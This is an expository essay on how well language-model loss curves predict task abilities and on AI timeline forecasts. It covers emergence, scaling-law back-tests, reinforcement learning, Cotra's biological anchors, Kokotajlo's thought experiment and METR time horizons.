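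### Sharp changes and surprising ones

People in this dispute confuse whether a jump in ability is real with whether anyone could have predicted it. Water freezes abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. Conversely, an ability that grows gradually will still surprise people who had no measurements of its early growth.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is mainly about whether the underlying change is abrupt. If they are right, exact-match scores exaggerate how suddenly models change. The scores are still relevant to a timeline, because usefulness can jump even when the probabilities improve gradually.

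To predict such a jump, rather than find a smooth curve beneath it afterwards, a forecaster needs the probability that small models assign to the right answers, evidence that its trend will continue, and an idea of how reliable the model must be. Scores alone are too coarse to distinguish very weak models. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 will usually solve none of a set of 2,000, just like a model that can't do the task at all. The GPT-3 paper reported arithmetic scores but not these probabilities, so outsiders had little to extrapolate. Later studies that tried to predict task scores in advance had better measurements.

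Wei and colleagues acknowledge that although loss on the six tasks fell smoothly, they could not use it to calculate the scale at which scores would rise. They also plotted MMLU scores against the models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and the curve had much the same shape as the one for compute. Perplexity and compute were closely correlated in the Gopher and Chinchilla models they used, so the graph could not show which better predicted the scores.

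A flat score, such as GPT-3's on Word in Context, can also lead forecasters to expect too little. When GPT-3 failed that test, Brown and colleagues suspected its architecture, which reads text only from left to right, or its training on next-token prediction. They proposed building a model of similar size that could read in both directions. PaLM later passed with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. A forecaster who treated GPT-3's score as a permanent limit would have been wrong, but the scores available in 2020 didn't show that more compute would be enough.

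BIG-bench includes two measures meant to describe these differences for each task. "Linearity" is high when scores rise steadily with scale, and "breakthroughness" is high when they rise only beyond some point. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the tasks follow such different trends that predictions like those of the scaling laws are unreliable for them.

Some abilities were missing from the graphs because nobody had thought to test them. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, researchers seem to have discovered GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples only after training it, and its ability to reason step by step only several months after the public began using it. The model's loss hadn't changed in the meantime. Ganguli and colleagues argue that because users can type anything, whole areas of competence can stay unknown until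 someone happens to enter the right input. Forecasters who had only loss curves and a fixed list of benchmarks could miss such an ability even in a model that already existed.

### Image classifiers that kept improving on a flat curve

A falling loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain, and the model may still gain abilities when its loss has nearly stopped falling. The best evidence from 2020 is Henighan and colleagues' experiment with images of 32 by 32 pixels.

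The researchers turned models that predicted the pixels of web images into classifiers for ImageNet, a large set of photographs that people have labelled by their contents. They removed each model's final layer, averaged its internal activity over all the pixels, and fed the result into a new layer that chose a label. They then trained the whole network on the labelled photographs, and did the same with identical networks that had never learned to predict pixels.

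Beyond about 10 million parameters, the pixel-prediction loss was close to its minimum and its curve was flattening. But the pretrained models' classification error rate and classification loss both continued to fall as power laws in model size, with no sign of levelling off in the range tested.

The networks without pretraining began to overfit as they grew, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Pretraining hardly helped the smallest models but greatly helped the larger ones, which also learned the labels faster.

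The fitted formula for these images shows why the pixel loss was a poor guide:

loss per token = 2.20 + (N / 63)^−0.13

where N is the number of parameters. Between 10 million and 400 million parameters, this loss falls from 2.41 to 2.33 nats, or about 3 per cent. The part above the constant falls from 0.21 to 0.13, which is 38 per cent. On a graph of the total loss the curve looks almost flat, although the models are still removing a large share of the errors that they can remove.

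The subject of a photograph also accounts for very little of the information in its pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so naming the right one takes at most 6.9 nats. The estimated irreducible loss for a whole web image of this size is about 6,800 nats, roughly a thousand times as much. Most of that presumably comes from colour and texture that nobody could predict. A model could therefore learn a lot about which objects are in its images while its total loss barely changed.

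If text behaves in the same way, a language model could keep gaining abilities after its loss curve had visibly flattened. The comparison is limited, though, because the image models became classifiers only after further training on labelled examples, while GPT-3 had to do its tasks from instructions and examples in its input. The experiment shows that pretraining helped the larger models classify images after this further training, but not that they could have classified them without it. Henighan and colleagues also offer a second interpretation, in which pretraining helps mainly by keeping large networks from overfitting the labelled photographs, a benefit that would matter less for a model that receives no further training.

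Classification improved steadily, so the experiment is evidence of continued progress and not of sudden new abilities. It also covers one fairly simple task on tiny images. Even if recognising an object depends on the last small part of the pixel loss, planning and scientific reasoning may not depend on the last part of the text loss. Nobody could run the same test on language in 2020, because GPT-3's loss had not begun to flatten.

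## How well loss has predicted task performance since 2020

Forecasters in 2020 had one family of eight models. Researchers have since released many more families, often with copies saved throughout training, so anyone can test a forecasting method by setting aside the strongest models and predicting their scores from the weaker ones. Loss predicts scores well among models trained on the same text. It predicts them much less accurately on individual tasks, when comparing models trained on different text, and after the further training that turns a text predictor into a product.

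### From compute to loss to score

The usual method resembles Finnveden's projections from GPT-3. Researchers first train several small models and fit a power law with a constant term to predict the loss at a larger compute budget. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the small models' losses and test scores, and use it to predict the score at that loss. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing web text for training, uses this method to compare datasets without training a large model on each one.

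The curve in Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, amounts to

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from there to the highest score the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at the halfway point, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Researchers can also measure loss on a benchmark's own text instead of averaging it over web pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows a method that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. The method predicts the loss on each benchmark's text, then uses a separate S-curve for each benchmark to convert that loss into a score. The loss on correct answers excludes the thousands of tokens unrelated to the task, and it can fall while the score is still no better than chance.

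Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the highest possible score is 95 per cent. Three small models have losses of 1.30, 1.10 and 0.95 on the correct answers. These losses fit a constant of 0.50 plus a reducible part that shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. With L₀ at 0.90 and k at 10, the S-curve gives the following scores.

| Compute (smallest model = 1) | Loss on correct answers | Score | |
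|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 26% | measured |
| 10 | 1.10 | 33% | measured |
| 100 | 0.95 | 51% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 71% | predicted |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 82% | predicted |

A small error in the loss matters most in the middle of the curve, where an error of 0.05 changes the score by about 9 points, compared with less than 1 point near the bottom.

Having only weak models to fit is a bigger problem. A different S-curve that levels off at 50 per cent passes exactly through the first two scores in the table, but it predicts 49 per cent for the largest model instead of 82. Only the third model's score shows which curve is better. A forecaster whose models all score near chance can predict a larger model's loss quite well and still have almost no idea how it will score on the task.

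### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind before GPT-4 had finished training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code, using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of automatically graded programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

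The coding forecast skipped the loss and went straight from compute to the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

On this scale, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as going from 10 to 100, so early progress is visible. But if the small models never solve a problem, their measured pass rate is zero, and its logarithm is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, though OpenAI's report shows this only in a graph and gives no numerical error. It was almost as good for the other groups except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

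OpenAI made a real forecast over a thousandfold increase in compute, on problems closer to paid work than the short questions of 2020. However, it covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, and a timeline depends more on the problems that OpenAI had to leave out.

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, that would have misled anyone extrapolating from smaller models. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

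### Back-tests on public models

Epoch AI's 2023 study of BIG-bench and MMLU covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training tokens, fitted S-curves to the weaker models' results, and compared the extrapolations with held-back scores. Predictions of overall scores for models with ten times the compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the error grew as the researchers extrapolated further.

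Individual tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10 per cent for more than half of them, but the predictions for some, especially multiple-choice tasks, were far off. Steep rises in score were hard to predict from low-scoring models, as in the example above. Because the study used estimated losses rather than measured ones, it tested whether compute and data predict scores, not whether measured loss does.

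If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A 6-point error in a prediction that far ahead is small enough for planning the next model, but the 2020 timelines extended decades ahead.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations on problems where a model has to write out a solution. They used eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from a school mathematics set and a competition mathematics set. They tried to predict the pass rate of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model.

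On the school problems, forecasts from compute were reliable only when the strongest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With weaker models, the fitted constants shifted and the error rose. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted pass rates against the probability a model gives a written reference solution. The constants in that formula barely changed, even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute.

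That stability suggests a fairly fixed relationship between the probability a model assigns to a good solution and its chance of producing one. But it didn't make the predictions more accurate overall, since all the methods had similar errors on the largest model. A forecaster would also have to predict the probability a future model would assign to the reference solution.

### When equal loss means equal ability

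*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that task performance scales reliably. Only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

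They also found that the text used to measure loss could change which training collection seemed better. When they measured loss on web pages, models trained on two collections followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On a conversational question-answering test, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection seemed better.

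In July 2026, a study of smaller models found a much closer link between loss and task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) examined how much a developer gains by reusing text when new text runs out. The study trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some on new text only, some on the same text many times, and some on paraphrases written by another model. When task performance was plotted against loss on held-out text, the runs from all sizes and strategies fell on one curve, so models with the same loss had similar task performance whether they were trained on new or repeated text.

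In February 2026, Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that a lower loss can go with a worse final model. They varied weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, and then fine-tuned each model by training it further on particular tasks. The results for one group of models with a billion parameters were as follows.

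| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining (nats per token) | Reasoning scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | noticeably higher |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | noticeably higher |

The model with the highest loss had a loss 3.7 per cent above the lowest. On GPT-3's curve, closing a gap of that relative size would take about twice the compute, yet the model with the highest loss learned the new tasks better than the one with the lowest. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay leaves a model's internal representations better organised and less closely fitted to its training text. Lower loss still tended to go with better results in their experiments, which had at most ten models in each group and none larger than 4 billion parameters.

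These studies compared models under quite different conditions.

| Study | Differences between models | Measure of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Size and training text, with different test formats in the two sets of experiments | Scores on single tasks |
| Qin and colleagues | Size, amount of text, and repetition or paraphrasing of one collection | Averages over several tasks |
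| Han and colleagues | Weight decay within each group of otherwise identical models | Scores after further training |

Averaging probably accounts for part of the disagreement, as it did in Epoch AI's study. Qin and colleagues also avoided scores near chance on harder tests, such as programming and school mathematics, by measuring the loss on the correct response instead of the share of correct answers. Predicting one loss from another is easier than predicting whether a model will succeed.

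Training text seems to matter even more. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that the pretraining data determined how losses on one body of text relate to losses on others and on tasks. Model size, tokenizer, training settings and even a change from transformers to a different architecture had little effect. This would explain why Qin and colleagues, who drew all their text from one collection, found a single curve.

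Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, adopt the view that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities beforehand. This view fits most of these results. Loss is therefore useful for comparing two designs, but forecasters still have to wait for the first model that shows an ability. The weight-decay experiments suggest that models with equal loss may no longer have equal abilities after further training.

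Even predictions of loss from compute can be wrong if the small models are badly tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, so poorly tuned small runs can give a misleading slope.

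### Predictors that use more than the average loss

Average loss can hide how well a model predicts the few tokens that matter for a task, so some researchers no longer weight all tokens equally. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), for example, weights tokens by how much they matter for a particular ability.

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a language model's later scores on a task from its past scores and the probabilities the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens. They trained the network on 144 public training runs, then used it to predict scores for the rest of each new run from the first fifth. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves an advantage by using the true loss at each later point rather than a predicted one.

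About 90 per cent of the improvement came from using past scores and dropping the fixed S-shape. Token probabilities supplied the remaining 10 per cent, and adding the average loss to past scores gave no further improvement. On model families that neither method had seen, the S-curves' errors were around four times as large as on familiar runs, and the neural network was still more accurate than the S-curves.

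The network also ranked pairs of unfinished runs correctly 76.6 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent for S-curves. This helps a developer decide which run to continue. But a predictor that relies mainly on past scores can't tell when an ability will emerge if those scores show no sign of it yet.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for earlier signs of progress. They feed a model an expert's written solution and record, at each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the next good step highly when given the previous ones. The researchers combine these measurements in 80 ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model was uncertain.

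A test of the method used copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved during its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training.

| Basis of the forecast | Typical error over ten benchmarks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions | 2.4 points | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Loss on web pages | 5.9 points | 9.4 | 0.1 |
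| Compute | 5.5 points | 10.5 | 3.6 |

The expert solutions halved the typical error, but no method was best on every benchmark. All the results come from a single training run, in which the text, tokenizer and architecture stayed the same. Loss on web pages should predict performance well under those conditions, but its predictions were still off by more than 9 points on HellaSwag.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

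In 2020 a forecaster could assume that pretraining produced more or less the finished system. This was still roughly true of exam knowledge in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4 scored almost the same on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to human text. A model can therefore get better at mathematics while its predictions of web pages stay the same, or may even get worse. Two developers could start with the same base model, and so the same loss, and end up with systems of very different ability.

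Longer reasoning further weakens the link between loss and task performance, because it changes the result without changing the model. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a graph in which the model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent as it used about a hundred times as much computation per question. A forecaster who tied ability to one threshold loss would have to choose which of these scores to count.

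An October 2025 analysis of OpenAI's graphs concluded that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from their ability to use much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one comparison. Reinforcement learning also helped when the length stayed the same, but ten times as much of it brought only about the same gain as letting the model reason for three times as long. These rates are rough because they were inferred from a few published graphs, some without numbers on the compute axis.

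Developers were soon using a lot of compute for this stage. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining. A scaling law for text prediction covers only pretraining, so a forecaster who enters the total compute will predict too low a loss. They may also underestimate what the finished system can do, because the formula leaves out what the model learned through reinforcement learning.

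Repeated attempts, like longer reasoning, can improve task performance without changing the model's loss. A model that solves a certain problem 5 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries. If a program can check the answers, as it often can in coding and mathematics, the user gets a correct one whenever the model produces it.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the scaling law depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt per school mathematics problem, the fitted curve for the Pythia models levelled off at a pass rate of around 14 per cent as training compute increased. With about 100 attempts, the curve no longer levelled off. The pass rate also rose faster with compute when the models had more attempts, so a trend measured with one attempt is a poor guide to the performance of a system that makes hundreds.

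Patel and colleagues made the most direct recent measurement of how far the link between loss and task performance has weakened. They compared how 18 reasoning models, from six families and with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, ranked by loss on web pages and by scores on six difficult benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 would mean no relationship. It was above 0.5 on two broad tests of academic knowledge, but only 0.25 on graduate-level science questions, programming contests and one of two mathematics competitions.

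Later training is only one possible reason for the low correlation. The models also differed in their pretraining text and tokenizers, and the researchers measured the loss of the finished models, not their base models. But a forecaster comparing real systems faces the same differences. Combining the expert-solution measures, with weights learned from other benchmarks and a sample of the models, raised the correlation to 0.81, so the models' token probabilities contained a good deal of information about their reasoning that the average loss did not reflect.

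## Why the same loss curves supported different dates

Forecasters in 2020 could agree on every published number and still predict dates for human-level AI that were decades apart. They had only the eight GPT-3 models to study. The measurements stopped at a loss of about 1.73 nats per token, and the abilities they cared about would appear only at some unknown lower loss. Researchers now have many model families to study, but they still have not found a way to tell from a loss curve when a model will gain an ability that no existing model has.

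### What eight models could rule out

Assume, generously, that a model's loss alone determines what it can do. Let f(L) be the success rate of a model with loss L on a given task. If the task is a week of a programmer's work and all eight GPT-3 models fail every time, then f is zero at eight values of L, the lowest of which is 1.73.

A step function f that is 0 above a threshold T and 1 at or below it fits all eight results perfectly for any T below 1.73. A gradual S-curve that starts to rise anywhere below 1.73 also fits, as does a function that is always 0.

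The table converts four possible thresholds into dates with GPT-3's compute law, starting in 2020.

| Threshold loss (nats per token) | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Year on the fast trend | Year on the slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5 times | 2021 | 2026 |
| 1.4 | 80 times | 2023 | 2036 |
| 1.2 | 2,000 times | 2026 | 2048 |
| 1.0 | 91,000 times | 2029 | 2062 |

On the fast trend, compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) takes from Epoch AI's data and projections. On the slow trend, developers never spend more than the cost of GPT-3, and hardware gets ten times cheaper every eight or nine years, which *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives as Ajeya Cotra's best guess in 2020.

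Eight failures are equally likely under every threshold below 1.73, so they rule out higher thresholds but don't change the forecaster's relative odds for the remaining ones. For tasks that GPT-3 could already partly do, the scores narrowed the possibilities a little, but Finnveden's straight lines and S-curves both fitted those scores and diverged when extrapolated.

### How a small exponent magnifies an error

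With GPT-3's exponent of 0.048, the compute needed to reach a loss L grows as L to the power −20.8 (1 divided by 0.048). A forecaster whose threshold is 10 per cent too high therefore underestimates the compute by a factor of 1.1 to the power 20.8, which is about 7. The error in years is

delay = 20.8 × ln(1 + error) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)

| Threshold too high by | Compute underestimated by | Delay on the fast trend | Delay on the slow trend |
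|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 times | 0.8 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 7 times | 1.6 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 45 times | 3 years | 14 years |

Nobody in 2020 could claim to know a loss threshold to within 20 per cent. Even the difference of nearly 2 per cent between OpenAI's two formulas for GPT-3's loss corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in compute.

If the loss has a floor, the magnification grows as the threshold approaches it. Under the Chinchilla formula, which has a floor of 1.69, reaching a loss of 1.89 takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Reaching 1.80, which is 5 per cent lower, takes about 8 × 10²⁵, or roughly 50 times as many. Under the pure power law, the same reduction requires less than 3 times as many operations.

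### Replacing the threshold loss with a brain

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and in what year a developer could afford it. Cotra avoided choosing a threshold loss by basing the compute estimate on six "biological anchors", which are comparisons with the human brain and with evolution.

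Three of the anchors carry most of the weight, and they share one calculation:

training compute = operations per subjective second × horizon length × number of samples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second, which is three or four words of text. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use about ten times as many operations per subjective second as the brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. Scaling laws then give the number of training samples, which rises with model size.

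The horizon length is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For next-token prediction it is a single token, about a quarter of a second of human reading. When a model is learning to plan experiments, it might take days or months to see whether a change helped.

Suppose a model needs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and 10¹⁴ samples. For the same size of model, training takes 10³⁰ operations with a horizon of one second, about 10³⁵ with a horizon of a day, and about 3 × 10³⁷ with a horizon of a year.

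Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the draft lists the anchors with the following medians and weights.

| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
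| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are too low | – | 10% |

The medians cover 13 orders of magnitude. Combined, the distribution has its midpoint at roughly 10³⁵ operations, about 300 billion times GPT-3's compute.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. The result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and warned that the numbers were still changing.

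This calculation replaces the function from loss to ability with an assumption that a network of roughly the brain's size will do a task as well as a person once it has trained on enough samples of that task. The forecaster then has to guess the network's size and the horizon instead of T.

Both the number of parameters and the horizon are very uncertain. According to Finnveden, Cotra's 80 per cent range for the number of parameters ran from 3 × 10¹¹, not much more than GPT-3 has, to 10¹⁸. In Finnveden's own projections, training compute grows as model size to the power 1.74, so that range covers about 11 orders of magnitude of compute. The horizon, which ranges from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), adds as many as nine more.

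Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that the draft's technical reviewers found the treatment of task types the most contentious part. One difficulty is that the length of a job doesn't determine its horizon. A model could practise writing a good next sentence a million times and then write an essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. Until someone has trained a model to do scientific research, it is hard to judge whether research can be divided up in the same way. Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent quantity.

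Some indirect evidence supported the assumption about size. Finnveden's benchmark trends approached their maximum near the parameter count in Cotra's median estimate, which Finnveden counted as modest support. Karnofsky mentions a comparison by an Open Philanthropy intern, who looked for honeybee abilities that AI models of similar size could not match and concluded that even the most impressive ones seemed within reach. But GPT-3 was, by the draft's estimates, slightly smaller than a mouse brain, so a model the size of a human brain was as far out of reach in 2020 as a loss of 1.0.

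Karnofsky later agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Claiming to bound timelines is weaker and more defensible than claiming to pinpoint them. Training one giant model by trial and error is about the least ingenious way to build transformative AI, so the compute it takes is a soft upper limit on what developers will need.

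### The part of the forecast that went wrong

By 2026 the median of 2050 looked much too late, mainly because Cotra's draft had assumed slow algorithmic progress, rather than because of her guesses about brains and horizons. Astral Codex Ten compares the draft's assumptions with what happened and finds the estimates of spending and hardware prices fairly close. But the draft assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, while the later estimate was 200 per cent. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image classifiers and said that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

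Effective compute, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Going from GPT-3 to 10³⁵ operations takes about 21 years at the slower rate and about 11 at the faster one. When one analyst put the newer growth figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten also reports that keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. The stability of the average does not establish which horizon is correct. A forecaster who believed only in the shortest horizons would have had a median of 10³² operations, compared with 10³⁷ for one who believed only in the longest. Those medians are nine years apart at the growth rate Cotra expected and five years apart at the actual rate.

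### Kokotajlo's trillionfold thought experiment

Daniel Kokotajlo thought the framework was excellent and that its compute distribution sat too high. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). By 2020, developers who in reality trained models with 10²³ operations would have had 10³⁵. The essay describes five things they could have built:

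- a brain-sized successor to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on tens of thousands of other games as well
- a "GPT-7" with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on text, audio and video, with thousands of copies organised into bureaucracies that divide up large tasks
- a simulated world in which creatures evolve under selection for intelligence
- a system that designs machines by testing huge numbers of variants in detailed simulations
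- simulated brains, based on scans, with the missing details filled in by trial and error.

Kokotajlo then asks how likely at least one such project would be to produce transformative AI within five years. Cotra's distribution implies about 50 per cent, because its median is near 10³⁵. Kokotajlo's answer is 90 per cent, and it would be 99 per cent if he did not allow for other people's opinions and unknown obstacles.

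The date Cotra's model forecasts depends partly on how much probability lies below 10³⁵ operations. Raising that share from 50 to 80 per cent lowers the median compute requirement to a level developers can afford sooner. Kokotajlo estimated that this change alone would move the median date from around 2050 to around 2040.

Some of the scenarios are weaker than they look. Kokotajlo expected GPT-7 to have about a quarter of GPT-3's loss, or 0.43 nats per token. That is less than half the lowest estimate of the entropy of web text, so no model could reach it on the text GPT-3 learned from. The essay also counts 10³⁴ operations for training GPT-7, but at six operations per parameter per token, training would use 6 × 10³⁴, more than half the budget. The evolution scenario needs to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate for natural evolution. But the argument requires only one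 of the five scenarios to work, and most of them don't depend on text prediction.

A critic's more basic complaint was that the essay's numbers sound huge but nobody knows how they relate to outcomes. One scenario runs its bureaucracies for 100 million steps, and there was no evidence of what 100 million steps would achieve that 100,000 would not. The essay replaces the unknown function from loss to ability with an unknown function from compute to ability, and readers have to imagine what it is.

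Another reader objected that a sceptic might accept that a trillionfold increase is enough but still see no reason to think a millionfold one is. Most of the probability would then fall just below 10³⁵, where it hardly affects the near future. The reply was that anyone who lowers the odds of needing more than a trillionfold increase has to spread that probability over all the smaller requirements. How much goes to the low ones depends on the odds the sceptic gave them before.

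### The forecasts side by side

The table includes two forecasts from after 2020 that start from a loss formula. The compute figures are multiples of GPT-3's.

| Bridge from loss or compute | Event being forecast | Compute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection of the loss curves, as a limit | Text prediction stops improving | 3 times | None given |
| Entropy of English, 2021 Metaculus forecast | Loss equals entropy | Not calculated | June 2022 (median) |
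| Human-level loss, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Loss is half of GPT-3's | 2.2 million times | 2027 or 2038 |
| Human-level loss, as Shlegeris and colleagues measured it | Loss equals a person's | Less than GPT-3's | About 2019 |
| Benchmark trends, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* | Near-perfect scores | 10⁵ to 10⁶ times | None given |
| Biological anchors, Cotra | Transformative AI | 3 × 10⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ times | 2052 (median) |
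| Biological anchors, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent example | Transformative AI | 80% chance of under 3 × 10¹¹ times | Around 2040 (median) |
| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | 3 × 10¹¹ times with median inputs | 2036, later 2029 (medians) |
| Liu's calculation | AI scientist that passes peer review | 10¹¹ times | 2133 |

The dates are for different events, so only some of the rows contradict each other. Those contradictions often don't come from different compute requirements. The last two rows have nearly the same compute requirement, but their dates are about a century apart.

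### Whether steady gains justified an update

People drew two opposite conclusions from the missing link between loss and capability. Some thought the loss was uninformative, which would make the trend GPT-3 had confirmed irrelevant to timelines. One forum commenter saw no connection between skill at predicting text and anything that matters for AI safety, since a model might predict text better than people just by learning trivial regularities. Another expected a GPT-6 with nearly human-level text prediction to be articulate but unable to plan, and thought two or three separate breakthroughs would still be missing.

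Branwen disagreed in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that experts who had failed to predict GPT-3, and could not explain why it worked, were in no position to assure anyone that the next leap was far away. Many researchers had expected the gains from size to fade, and Branwen too had thought the curves might bend before 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 passed that size with no visible bend, and it also learned new tasks from examples. Models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, which is little compared with government projects.

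The sceptics were right that the loss data could not favour one threshold below 1.73 over another. But GPT-3's result made it more likely that more compute would keep lowering the loss, so anyone who thought a larger budget might reach the threshold for an ability had a reason to expect that ability sooner.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that the compute requirement for transformative AI lies between GPT-3's compute and 10³⁵ operations, and spreads that probability evenly over the 11.5 orders of magnitude. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it covers 5.6 of those orders in a decade, so the chance of transformative AI within ten years is 24 per cent. Replacing the 50 per cent with Kokotajlo's 90 per cent raises the chance to 44 per cent. On the slow trend, the two figures are 5 and 9 per cent. A forecaster who knows nothing about where in the range the requirement lies can't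 assign no probability to the lower part of the range.

The figure also depends on how the probability is spread. Spreading the same 50 per cent evenly over the loss, from 1.73 down to the 0.49 that the power law gives at 10³⁵ operations, raises the fast-trend figure from 24 to 32 per cent, and the data don't favour either way of spreading it. So Branwen had the better argument about the direction of the update, but the sceptics could fairly object to anyone who attached a precise date to it.

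### Extrapolating measured ability instead

Later forecasters mostly stopped trying to find a function linking loss to capability. Once models could do substantial pieces of work, researchers could measure that work directly and extrapolate the trend over time. That trend includes the effects of better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, none of which the 2020 loss curves cover.

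METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the most widely used measure. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and run models on the same set. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

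That is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had found the same rate, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It used this rate to support a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence. The post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown by November.

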